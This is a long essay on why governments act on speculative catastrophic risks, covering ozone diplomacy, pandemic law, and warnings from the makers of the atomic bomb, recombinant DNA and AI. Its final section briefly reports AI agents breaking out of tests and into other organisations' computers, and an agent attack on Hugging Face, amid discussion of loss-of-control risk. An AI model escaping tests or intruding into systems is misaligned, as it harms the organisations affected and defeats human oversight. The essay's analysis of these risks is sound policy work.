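The size of the cut required by the treaty also came from bargaining. The United States had first sought a 95 per cent reduction, and the EPA had calculated that just keeping CFCs in the air at their existing level would take a cut of about 85 per cent. Delegates in Montreal settled on 50 per cent. Experts had convinced governments to act, but not to adopt the reduction that the experts' own models indicated was needed.

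Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that ozone depletion had a mainly technological solution, so the firms that controlled the technology had a large say in what governments could do. DuPont's behaviour in 1986 supports this argument. In a position statement, DuPont held that CFCs posed no immediate danger at current emissions but conceded that emissions three to five times as high would cause significant ozone loss. It then backed international limits and indicated that substitutes could be ready in about five years if there was a market for them. A company that expected regulation at home had good reason to want its foreign competitors under the same rules, and to sell the replacements.

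Industrial interest, however, does not explain well how the subject arose. DuPont had every reason to fight the theory in 1975, and it did. The substitutes it offered in 1986 were not yet on sale, and it had slowed its work on them around 1980, when the prospect of regulation receded. The threat of regulation therefore came first, and it existed because scientists had kept pursuing the theory through a decade of falling estimates. Companies had much more influence on how fast and cheaply the world could give up CFCs.

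### How national scientists became one authority

In the early 1980s, American, British and European bodies each reviewed the science and reached different conclusions about how serious ozone depletion was, so a minister who opposed controls could cite her own country's scientists. The WMO had issued its first global statement on ozone depletion in 1975 (WMO, 2025), but such a statement does not commit a skeptical government's scientists to its conclusions.

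Robert Watson, a British chemist at NASA, helped replace these competing reviews with a joint one. About 150 scientists from 11 countries worked on an assessment that the WMO, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), NASA and several other agencies published in early 1986, before the protocol talks opened. Delegates could still disagree about what to do, but those who rejected the findings now had to contradict scientists from their own countries who had helped write them. The Montreal Protocol required such assessments at least every four years.

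The 2026 edition shows how the procedure builds authority. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), from the American atmospheric agency NOAA, names four co-chairs, from Britain, the United States and Rwanda, and says that hundreds of experts write or review the text. Authors circulate a first draft, then revise it for outside reviewers. According to NOAA's timetable, the assessment could cite only papers that journals had accepted by 1 June 2026. A panel then met in Geneva for five days in July to agree the summary that governments read. NOAA's list of authors includes someone from an American trade association for air conditioning and refrigeration, an industry that once disputed the science.

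In 1975, anyone who raised ozone depletion was relying on two chemists whom a trade magazine had linked to the KGB. After 1986, an official worried about her reputation could cite a document with the UN's name on it, which made the subject much safer to raise.

But the joint assessment came after the American aerosol ban and the Vienna Convention, and it did not stop Gigot or Hodel from reopening the question in Washington. Writing a report together also helped scientists who disagreed about ozone to converge because they could measure reaction rates, fly instruments into the ozone hole and compare readings over decades. A joint assessment of a risk that nobody can measure might only record the disagreement.

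### Acting before there were victims

Governments acted on a contested theory when no doctor could identify a patient whom CFCs had harmed. A speculative risk can therefore lead to a treaty without a disaster or final proof.

Campaigners for ozone protection had unusual advantages. The harm was cancer, which people took seriously and economists could count. A small number of companies made nearly all the CFCs, so negotiators knew whom to persuade. Governments could begin with spray cans, which hardly anyone needed, and leave refrigerators until substitutes were in sight. American law gave campaigners a way to force action at home, which made a treaty attractive to the firms it would regulate. States could also start with a modest agreement and tighten the rules as evidence arrived, which would have been impossible if the first sign of trouble had been the catastrophe itself. Because ozone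 is a single case with all these advantages, it is hard to say which mattered most.

Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that the 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

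The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a maximum shortfall of 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, which kept the air inside cold enough for the icy clouds to form. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. NASA's Paul Newman estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.

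## Pandemics and the effect of repeated harm

Few people laugh at a health minister who says that another pandemic will come. Influenza alone caused four between 1918 and 2009, and the UN has had a permanent health agency, the World Health Organization, since 1948. When the British government published its first register of national risks in 2008, it ranked pandemic influenza as the gravest. In 2016 it rehearsed for one in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The plans had not improved much by the time COVID-19 arrived. The obstacle was less embarrassment about the subject than ministers turning to other things after they had accepted that the danger was real.

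People can forget even a catastrophe. In September 2026 Khalilur Rahman, the president of the UN General Assembly, opened a meeting on pandemics by comparing COVID-19 to a fever dream. "Sometimes it is easier to pretend that it never happened," he said, according to ABC News' *UN tries to build momentum on pandemic preparedness* (2026). By then, wars, natural disasters and AI had displaced pandemics as the main subjects of the Assembly's annual gathering.

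Repeated outbreaks have nevertheless taken pandemics higher up the ladder of attention than asteroids have gone.

| Event | Deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | 774 | Binding duty: the International Health Regulations of 2005 |
| Avian influenza, from 2003 | a few hundred | Dedicated body: a UN coordinator, 2005 |
| Influenza, 2009 | more than 17,900 confirmed by April 2010 | Declared emergency, then an inquiry into exaggeration |
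| Ebola, 2014–16 | about 11,300 | Security Council resolution and a temporary UN mission |
| COVID-19, from late 2019 | about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020–21 | Binding duty: amended Regulations, plus a treaty that states cannot yet sign |

The number of deaths is a poor predictor of how states respond. By these figures, COVID-19 killed about 19,000 times as many people as SARS, but states finished their legal response to SARS within two years.

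### SARS, avian influenza and the duty to report

SARS, a coronavirus disease that causes severe pneumonia, emerged in southern China in November 2002. Chinese officials told WHO almost nothing until February 2003. This broke no international rule, because states then had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The disease reached nearly 30 countries before health workers contained it in July 2003.

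Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, a state must tell WHO within 24 hours of judging that an event of any kind may be an international health emergency. WHO can also question governments based on unofficial reports. States had until 2012 to build a basic capacity to detect and respond to outbreaks.

SARS was only partly responsible for the revision of the International Health Regulations. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's members, had asked for a revision in 1995, so the outbreak, like the Chelyabinsk explosion, came while a text was already being prepared. But SARS probably changed more than Chelyabinsk did, because the revision had dragged on for eight years and the disease had just emptied the hotels of Hong Kong, Singapore and Toronto. Yet by the end of 2014 only about a third of states said they had built the capacities the Regulations require, and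 there is no penalty for failing to comply.

Avian influenza was a more speculative threat. The H5N1 strain has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it does not pass easily from one person to another. In September 2005 David Nabarro, whom the UN had just appointed to coordinate its response, said that a pandemic could kill between 5 million and 150 million people. WHO distanced itself from his figures the next day and gave a range of 2 million to 7.4 million. Even so, in November President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare. Such a wide disagreement might have discredited a warning about a less familiar risk, but the influenza of 1918, which killed perhaps 50 million people, was enough of a precedent for this one to be taken seriously.

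H5N1 also led to a dispute over sharing virus samples that still delays pandemic law. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the virus abroad, because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Under a framework that WHO's members agreed in 2011, companies that use influenza samples promise vaccines, money or other help in return, but the framework does not cover other diseases.

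### The backlash of 2010

A new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in Mexico and the United States in April 2009, and WHO declared a pandemic on 11 June. The declaration activated "sleeping contracts" that several European governments had signed with vaccine makers, some of them just after the avian influenza scare. Most cases were mild. By December, only about 10 per cent of the population had been vaccinated in countries such as Germany, France and Britain.

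That month Wolfgang Wodarg, a German epidemiologist and politician, tabled a motion called "Faked pandemics" in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which had urged governments to support an asteroid survey in 1996. The assembly gave the inquiry to a British MP, Paul Flynn. His report, *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (Flynn, 2010), made several charges:

- The British health department had said to expect about 65,000 deaths, then cut this to 1,000. By January 2010 it had recorded 360.
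- France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and managed to cancel 50 million. It spent €365 million and vaccinated 5.7 million people, which works out at about €64 each.
- Until May 2009 WHO had described an influenza pandemic as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". It dropped this wording weeks before declaring one.
- WHO would not name the members of the committee that advised it, so nobody could check whether vaccine makers were paying them.

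Flynn called H1N1 "a pandemic that never really was" (PharmaTimes, *Pharma slammed over “the pandemic that never was”*) and wanted governments to take "a more critical stand" on future warnings. In June, the full PACE assembly adopted a resolution based on his report (PACE, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, 2010).

Flynn had good grounds to complain about secrecy and about changing a definition in the middle of an outbreak. His criticism of the forecasts is weaker. The figure of 65,000 deaths was the British government's worst case for planning, the top of a range that began at about 3,100. Keiji Fukuda, WHO's adviser on the pandemic, told the inquiry that he would rather have a moderate pandemic and plenty of vaccine than a severe one and too little. In June 2009 nobody knew how severe the pandemic would be, so the mild outcome does not show that the purchases were foolish. In 2012 researchers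 estimated that the virus had killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year, most of them under 65. In 2011 a review for WHO led by the American health-policy scholar Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of commercial influence and concluded that the world was ill prepared for a severe pandemic.

The report also describes something like the giggle factor in reverse. Flynn feared that when the facts are uncertain, policymakers choose whatever protects them from later accusations, which he called the "umbrella phenomenon". If a harm has struck before, officials may well expect to suffer more for ignoring it than for exaggerating it. But since 2010 they have also known what happened to people who warned of a pandemic that turned out mild. Which penalty they fear more probably depends on how the last outbreak ended.

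France's supply of face masks suggests that the second fear can do damage. The state held about a billion surgical masks in 2010 and fewer than 150 million when COVID-19 arrived. Ridicule of the vaccine purchases only partly explains the decline, since the government had also made employers responsible for some masks and found many old ones unfit for use. Still, few French ministers in those years are likely to have wanted to defend another large purchase for a pandemic that might not come.

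### Ebola at the Security Council

On 18 September 2014, in resolution 2177, the Security Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, the first time it had described an outbreak that way. About 130 states co-sponsored the resolution. Within days the UN had set up its first emergency health mission, which closed in July 2015.

By the time of the vote, Ebola had killed more than 2,600 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières had called the outbreak out of control in June, but WHO did not declare an emergency until 8 August. In internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015, officials worried that a declaration would anger the affected countries, harm their economies and disrupt the pilgrimage to Mecca. The abuse WHO had received over influenza may also have contributed to the delay. The emails do not rule this out,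 because people seldom put fear for their own reputations in writing.

One forecast for Ebola also proved far too high. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that cases could reach 1.4 million by January if nobody did more to stop the disease. The whole outbreak had about 28,600. Some critics called the estimate alarmist, but it led to nothing like the inquiry of 2010. Foreign help had arrived in the meantime, and with so many people visibly dying, it was hard to accuse anyone of inventing the danger.

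### The warning of 2019 and COVID-19

After Ebola, WHO and the World Bank created the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel of politicians, scientists and agency heads. Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway and former head of WHO, co-chaired it. In September 2019 the board warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and that governments were not ready.

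The board had evidence, authority and a long record of past pandemics, and nobody laughed at it, but governments did very little. Around three months later, patients in Wuhan began to fall ill with an unexplained pneumonia. Nobody could have made the world ready in three months, so Fineberg's warning, which governments had heard eight years before the board's, is a fairer test.

The Security Council did not adopt a resolution on COVID-19 until 1 July 2020, more than three months after WHO had called the disease a pandemic, because China and the United States disagreed about whether the text should mention WHO. Agreement on Ebola had been easier because no permanent member was accusing another of causing the outbreak.

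### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO members decided in December 2021 to negotiate a treaty. They missed their May 2024 deadline, and one of the last disputes was over whether companies should have to share the know-how for making vaccines. Health Policy Watch's *The Pandemic Agreement is adopted* explains that negotiators settled it with a footnote defining the phrase "as mutually agreed", which they attached to each mention of technology transfer.

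A committee approved the text by 124 votes to none on 19 May 2025, after an unexpected call for a vote, and the full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) lists the 11 states that abstained, among them Russia, Iran, Israel, Italy and Poland. The United States was absent. President Trump had ordered its withdrawal from WHO in January 2025, and it has since left.

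The duties in the text of the agreement (WHO, 2025) are broad but soft. A state that joins must:

- plan how to prevent and detect outbreaks, including those that start in laboratories;
- strengthen its health system, workforce and drug regulators;
- "maintain or increase" its own spending on pandemics, "as necessary";
- encourage companies to license their products and share their methods;
- report periodically on what it has done.

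Many of these duties apply only "subject to the availability of resources" or "as appropriate", and the body that reviews states' progress must be "non-punitive". Because opponents had claimed that the treaty would let WHO shut down countries, Article 22 denies WHO any power to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

The most specific promise depends on an annex that does not exist yet. States would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to about 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments as they made them, at least half of it as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. This would extend Indonesia's 2011 bargain to other diseases.

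Negotiators failed to finish the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2026, and Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that they asked for up to another year. The main disagreement is about who may use the sequences. Developed countries want to let users remain anonymous, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries object that nobody could then trace a vaccine to the country that supplied the sequence, or make its manufacturer give anything in return. Companies may stay out of a system that binds them to contracts before they know whether a sequence is useful. In September, delegates were still debating what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", as Ramakrishnan (2026) describes in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*.

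A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a finished text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds, in January, February and March, before the Assembly of May 2027. Nobody can sign the agreement until states adopt the annex. It will then enter into force 30 days after the 60th ratification.

The UN General Assembly could not adopt even a non-binding declaration on pandemics by consensus. It had planned to do so on 25 September 2026, but the United States objected to "divisive ideologies" and to mentions of the annex. The Assembly passed the declaration on 12 October by 153 votes to 3, with Argentina and Israel joining the United States in voting against, according to allAfrica's *General Assembly Adopts Pandemic Declaration, but Not By Consensus*.

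Changing the existing Regulations was much easier. The Assembly adopted amendments in June 2024, and they took effect in September 2025 for most states, though not for the United States, which opted out. This was partly because a treaty binds only the states that ratify it, while amended Regulations bind every state that does not opt out in time.

The amendments also respond to the argument of 2009 by putting severity back in the definition. The head of WHO can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the ordinary international one. The disease must be spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or be at "high risk" of doing so, and it must call for a coordinated international response. WHO has to be able to act on risk alone if the declaration is to come in time to help, so its next head could follow the rules exactly and still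 face an inquiry if the disease turned out to be mild.

### Disease X and laboratory pathogens

Pandemic risk still attracts some ridicule. In 2018 WHO added "Disease X" to its list of research priorities, as a placeholder for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to cause human disease. The reasoning was sound, and many scientists later called COVID-19 the first Disease X, but the name sounds fictional. When the World Economic Forum held a session on Disease X at Davos in January 2024, people online claimed that the participants were planning to release a virus. Like Wodarg's motion, this was more an accusation than a joke. Officials can usually withstand jokes about their interest in hypothetical diseases, but a rumour that they are planning an outbreak may do more lasting damage to their reputations.

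Officials, including a president who had read *The Cobra Event*, have taken the threat of deliberately altered pathogens fairly seriously. In 2011 two laboratories revealed that they had changed H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked journals to withhold the details, and in 2014 the US government suspended funding for some work of this kind. The Soviet Union had run a huge biological weapons programme, so officials could easily see that someone might misuse such research.

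Recorded victims had made it safe to talk about pandemics, but not about every possible cause of one, and the origin of COVID-19 was an awkward subject. In February 2020 a group of scientists condemned "conspiracy theories" that the virus was not natural, in a letter to *The Lancet*. Fifteen months later, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that an accidental release from a laboratory deserved a proper investigation, though the evidence about the virus had changed little. One of the 18, Alina Chan, told NBC News that colleagues had kept quiet earlier for fear of being associated with Trump or with racists. If she is right, this is preference falsification as Kuran describes it, among experts discussing a disease that was killing people every day.

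### Panic and neglect

Health officials often say that governments go through a cycle of panic and neglect, spending freely during an outbreak and losing interest once it ends, leaving them no better prepared for the next one. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board made this complaint in 2019, and the World Bank used the phrase "panic and neglect" in the title of a 2017 report.

American spending is a reasonable test because Congress votes emergency money separately from the regular programme that pays for state and local preparedness. The figures below for the regular programme are rounded.

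| Alarm | Emergency money | Regular programme that fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| Avian influenza, December 2005 | $3.8 billion | $820 million |
| H1N1 influenza, June 2009 | $7.7 billion | $750 million |
| Ebola, December 2014 | $5.4 billion | $660 million |
| Zika, September 2016 | $1.1 billion | $660 million |
| COVID-19, March 2020 (first instalment) | $8.3 billion | $675 million |

The panic is easy to see in the emergency funding, although that money paid for different things, including vaccines and foreign aid. The neglect looks less like a cycle, because regular funding gradually fell despite repeated alarms. It was about $940 million in 2002, after the anthrax attacks, and had halved by 2020 after adjusting for inflation. Congress seems to have treated emergency money as a substitute for regular spending.

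WHO's own finances fit the claim better. Its budget for outbreaks and crises fell from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15, just before it needed the money for Ebola. Afterwards its members approved a new emergencies programme and a contingency fund.

Outbreaks have tended to leave behind rules and offices that last better than their budgets. The International Health Regulations of 2005 survived the 2009 backlash, and the European Union still has the disease-control centre it opened after SARS. Between outbreaks, however, such institutions depend on what governments will pay. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up in 2022, soon had pledges of about $2 billion in total, but WHO and the Bank had estimated the gap in international funding at $10.5 billion a year.

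Money does not guarantee readiness either. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States as the best prepared of 195 countries, but it went on to have one of the highest COVID-19 death tolls among rich countries. South Korea did much better. After an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first COVID-19 test in early February 2020, when the country had fewer than 20 known cases.

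South Korea is a narrow exception to the pattern of panic and neglect. The harm it suffered was recent and domestic, and it exposed a specific fault that officials could correct with a specific law. Most governments had seen SARS, MERS and Ebola mainly in other countries. They were willing to discuss pandemics, and even to accept legal duties about them, without paying for much. In October 2026, 153 states supported a declaration acknowledging that the world is still insufficiently prepared, according to allAfrica's *UN Adopts Pandemic Declaration As U.S., Israel and Argentina Vote Against*. At the time, Ebola was spreading in Congo faster than in any earlier outbreak.

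## When the makers of a technology warn against it

Officials worried about a new technology can't cite a death toll like that of the 1918 pandemic, but they can sometimes cite public warnings from its makers that it could cause catastrophe. Such warnings ought to be hard to laugh at, because makers know the technology better than their audience and seem to have good reason to keep quiet. Courts reason similarly when they accept second-hand evidence of a remark that was against the speaker's own interest.

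### How far a warning should change an official's mind

Suppose an official thinks a technology has a 10 per cent chance of being catastrophically dangerous. She also thinks its makers would warn her 60 per cent of the time if it were dangerous and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. Out of 100 such technologies, 10 would be dangerous, and she would hear warnings about 6 of those and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. If she hears a warning, the chance that the technology is dangerous is therefore 6 in 24, or 25 per cent.

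Now suppose half the makers of harmless technologies also issue warnings, because danger makes a product sound impressive. She would hear 45 false warnings along with the 6 true ones.

| | Makers seldom exaggerate | Makers often exaggerate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of a warning if it is not | 20% | 50% |
| Her belief after a warning | 25% | 12% |
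| Her belief if the makers say nothing | 5% | 8% |

Most of the argument about AI companies' warnings is about the second row. Three independent warnings, each three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, would raise her belief to 75 per cent. But if all three companies have the same commercial reason to sound alarming, the second and third warnings add very little.

A warning can also make an official safer from ridicule, even if it barely changes her mind. If her belief in the risk rises only from 10 to 12 per cent, she can still quote the head of a large company, and anyone who mocks her concern must mock his too. A maker's warning can therefore make a subject respectable even when the warning is poor evidence. Governments may still decline to discuss the subject, or may discuss it without making rules.

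### The physicists and the bomb

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the American atomic bomb project, tried to stop their government from using the bomb on Japan without warning. James Franck, a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired the group. The Franck Report argued that a surprise attack would start an arms race, and proposed demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island in front of representatives of the United Nations. It also argued that the United States could not keep its lead for long, estimating that other countries might need three or four years to catch up. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years later.

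Franck took the report to Washington but did not get to see the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. On 16 June four scientists with more influence, among them Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. When makers disagree, officials can follow the ones who support their existing plans. Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist to raise the matter, had urged Winston Churchill in 1944 to consider international control. Churchill then wrote that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

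The scientists who warned about the atomic bomb did not face ridicule, because the officials they warned were funding it and the project was secret from the public. By the time the scientists could speak openly, people took the subject seriously because of Hiroshima.

Scientists from the bomb laboratories then lobbied hard against a bill of October 1945 that would have given the armed forces a large say over atomic research and threatened scientists with prison for breaches of secrecy. They formed a federation, visited congressmen and wrote for newspapers. Critics called them the "league of frightened men", but the scientists won over Senator Brien McMahon. In August 1946 President Truman signed McMahon's alternative, which put atomic energy under a civilian commission. The scientists were partly protecting their own freedom to work, so their warning was not wholly against their interest.

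On 24 January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and inspecting for them. The scientists' campaign helped to make international control a popular idea, but the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada had already proposed such a commission in November 1945, and the Soviet Union had agreed in December. The commission failed because the United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. The Assembly dissolved the commission in 1952, and the first treaty to limit nuclear tests came only in 1963.

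### The biologists who stopped their own experiments

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked him what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One kind would have made bacteria able to produce new toxins or resist antibiotics, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

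Nobody had been harmed, and the imagined accident could easily have come from a film, but the letter worked almost at once. As far as anyone knows, biologists observed the moratorium until February 1975, when about 140 of them met at Asilomar, California, along with lawyers and journalists. They agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside one, and not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976.

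The signatories had to persuade other biologists, and they were among the best known in the field. They were also giving up experiments they wanted to do while competing for discoveries, and that sacrifice made their warning believable. The NIH paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding money, without a new law.

The wider public was harder to manage. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months, and the mayor worried publicly about monsters. Congress considered more than a dozen bills but passed none, and many scientists who had accepted the guidelines lobbied against them. Senator Edward Kennedy had complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private, since they alone had imposed the moratorium and lifted it. On this view, Asilomar was partly a way of avoiding stricter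 rules. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979 as evidence accumulated that the experiments were safer than Berg had feared. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

Asilomar quickly led to rules, but not intergovernmental ones. Britain and other countries wrote their own national rules. The first global treaty on genetically modified organisms dates from 2000 and mainly covers their movement across borders.

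### A Senate hearing and a single sentence

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He proposed an agency to license the most capable AI systems, safety standards including tests for whether a system could copy itself, and independent audits. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall a large company coming to plead for regulation. That made the warning look as if it went against the company's interest. Altman also said he held no shares in OpenAI.

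The exchange about extinction was more awkward, and neither the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, nor Altman seemed keen to discuss the subject at length. Blumenthal quoted Altman's 2015 remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman then said it was causing "significant harm to the world".

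Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it, and it was short enough for a politician to read aloud in full.

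Within days of the experts' one-sentence warning, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the government was "looking very carefully" at it. In October he quoted it in a speech, adding that he did not want to be alarmist. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it to the European Parliament in September and proposed a global panel on AI modelled on the one for climate change. Neither had to claim that extinction was likely, because each could attribute the claim to hundreds of experts. This fits the threshold argument, since a list of signatories lets an official speak after hundreds of others already have.

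The warnings of May 2023 produced few rules directly. Congress did not create the licensing agency Altman proposed. The European Union's AI Act did impose duties on makers of the most powerful models, but committees of the European Parliament had already approved rules for such models on 11 May, five days before Altman testified.

### The executives at the Security Council

By 2026 some makers were asking for AI development itself to slow down. Employees of AI companies wrote an open letter on the subject, "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised that OpenAI would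 do the same. President Trump responded, Axios reported, that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president.

In a January essay, Amodei complained that talk of doom in 2023 and 2024 had often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). But he thought the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in those years.

On 23 September 2026, he, Altman, Bengio and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. France, which held the presidency, convened the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI spreads expertise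 that people could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

Altman acknowledged the giggle factor openly. Some of what AI builders had said, he told the Council, was so dystopian that it sounded like "the plot of bad science-fiction movies", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). He went on to warn that people could lose control of the future to AI. Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two main dangers and made three suggestions:

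- narrow agreements that every state could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons;
- methods of evaluation that keep pace with AI development;
- common global standards for testing whether AI systems could escape control or be misused.

Delangue spoke as the victim of an attack by OpenAI's agents, but he was the least alarmed of the executives. He said that "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" had increased public fear after the attack, and that the biggest risk was the unequal distribution of powerful AI. He recommended openly available models, which his company hosts.

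The Council had already heard other makers disagree with the warning. The UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), its verbatim record from that December, lists Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among the invited speakers. In 2023 LeCun had told the BBC that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". A delegate who wants to dismiss Amodei can therefore cite a maker who agrees with her, much as Stimson's advisers could cite Oppenheimer.

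Ministers took the executives seriously but drew opposite conclusions. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the British reply in full. Ed Miliband, the foreign secretary, called the speakers the technology's founders and based his argument on their standing. He argued that because they had said they could not be left to prevent disaster alone, governments could not claim that nobody had warned them. He asked for rigorous testing of advanced models, government access to what companies know, and stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks.

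Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment with the dawn of the atomic age and called for regulation, ABC News reports. The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, supported closer international cooperation but warned against technological cliques and "digital hegemony". Kratsios, the White House science adviser who opposed any new global governance, told the Council that free people "refuse to be ruled by fear". He did not laugh at the warning, but President Trump had come close the day before. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, Trump told the General Assembly about people who claim that AI could "kill us all" and proposed renaming the technology "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it "sound fake".

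It is hard to say how much the executives added. Bengio, an academic, had warned the Council about loss of control in September 2025, at the debate recorded in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*. A year later he repeated the warning alongside the executives, and ministers held a meeting devoted to it. But by then AI agents had also broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. Either the executives or the incidents could explain the greater attention, and France may have invited the executives because of the incidents.

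### The charge of self-interested hype

Critics think a warning from an AI company is more like an advertisement than an admission. A cigarette maker gains nothing by saying that cigarettes kill, because smokers aren't paying for lethality. But AI companies sell capability, and a system that could take over the world would presumably also be good at tasks customers pay for, such as writing software.

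One passage in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* could serve as both a warning and an advertisement. It warns that political institutions are far too slow for AI, noting that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. That progress could also appeal to investors. Quartz similarly read his January essay as partly "a positioning statement".

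Warnings can also lead to rules that hurt competitors. A large company can afford the legal work needed to get a licence, but the expense may put a small one out of business. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, said in 2023 that some large companies were stoking fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Economists call an alliance between sincere campaigners and people who stand to profit "bootleggers and Baptists", after the preachers who wanted to ban Sunday sales of alcohol and the smugglers who profited from the ban. The sincerity of some people in a campaign therefore does not show that the others are sincere.

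In March 2023, four other critics who research the social effects of AI, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, argued that talk of hypothetical catastrophe distracts from harms that companies are already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power. Companies would have a legal reason to prefer discussing hypothetical disasters, since they can't be sued over harm that hasn't happened.

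The most damaging evidence against these warnings is that the makers keep building the technology. Franck's group was not selling bombs, and Berg put off his own experiment before asking others to do the same. Critics say that someone who believed his product might end humanity would surely stop making it, so a maker who continues either does not believe it or has alarming judgement. The companies usually answer that a rival would carry on if they stopped. Bengio rejected this at the Security Council. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports him saying that governments should not accept the companies' claim to be trapped in a race, and that the race was the product of their own choices.

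Bengio nonetheless thinks the danger is real. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt, and answered that independent experts had validated the agents' recent behaviour. He is a professor in Montreal, and many other academics without shares in AI companies signed the 2023 statement. Academics can gain attention and research grants from alarm, but they do not profit when a rival company needs a licence. Hinton left Google in May 2023 so he could speak freely.

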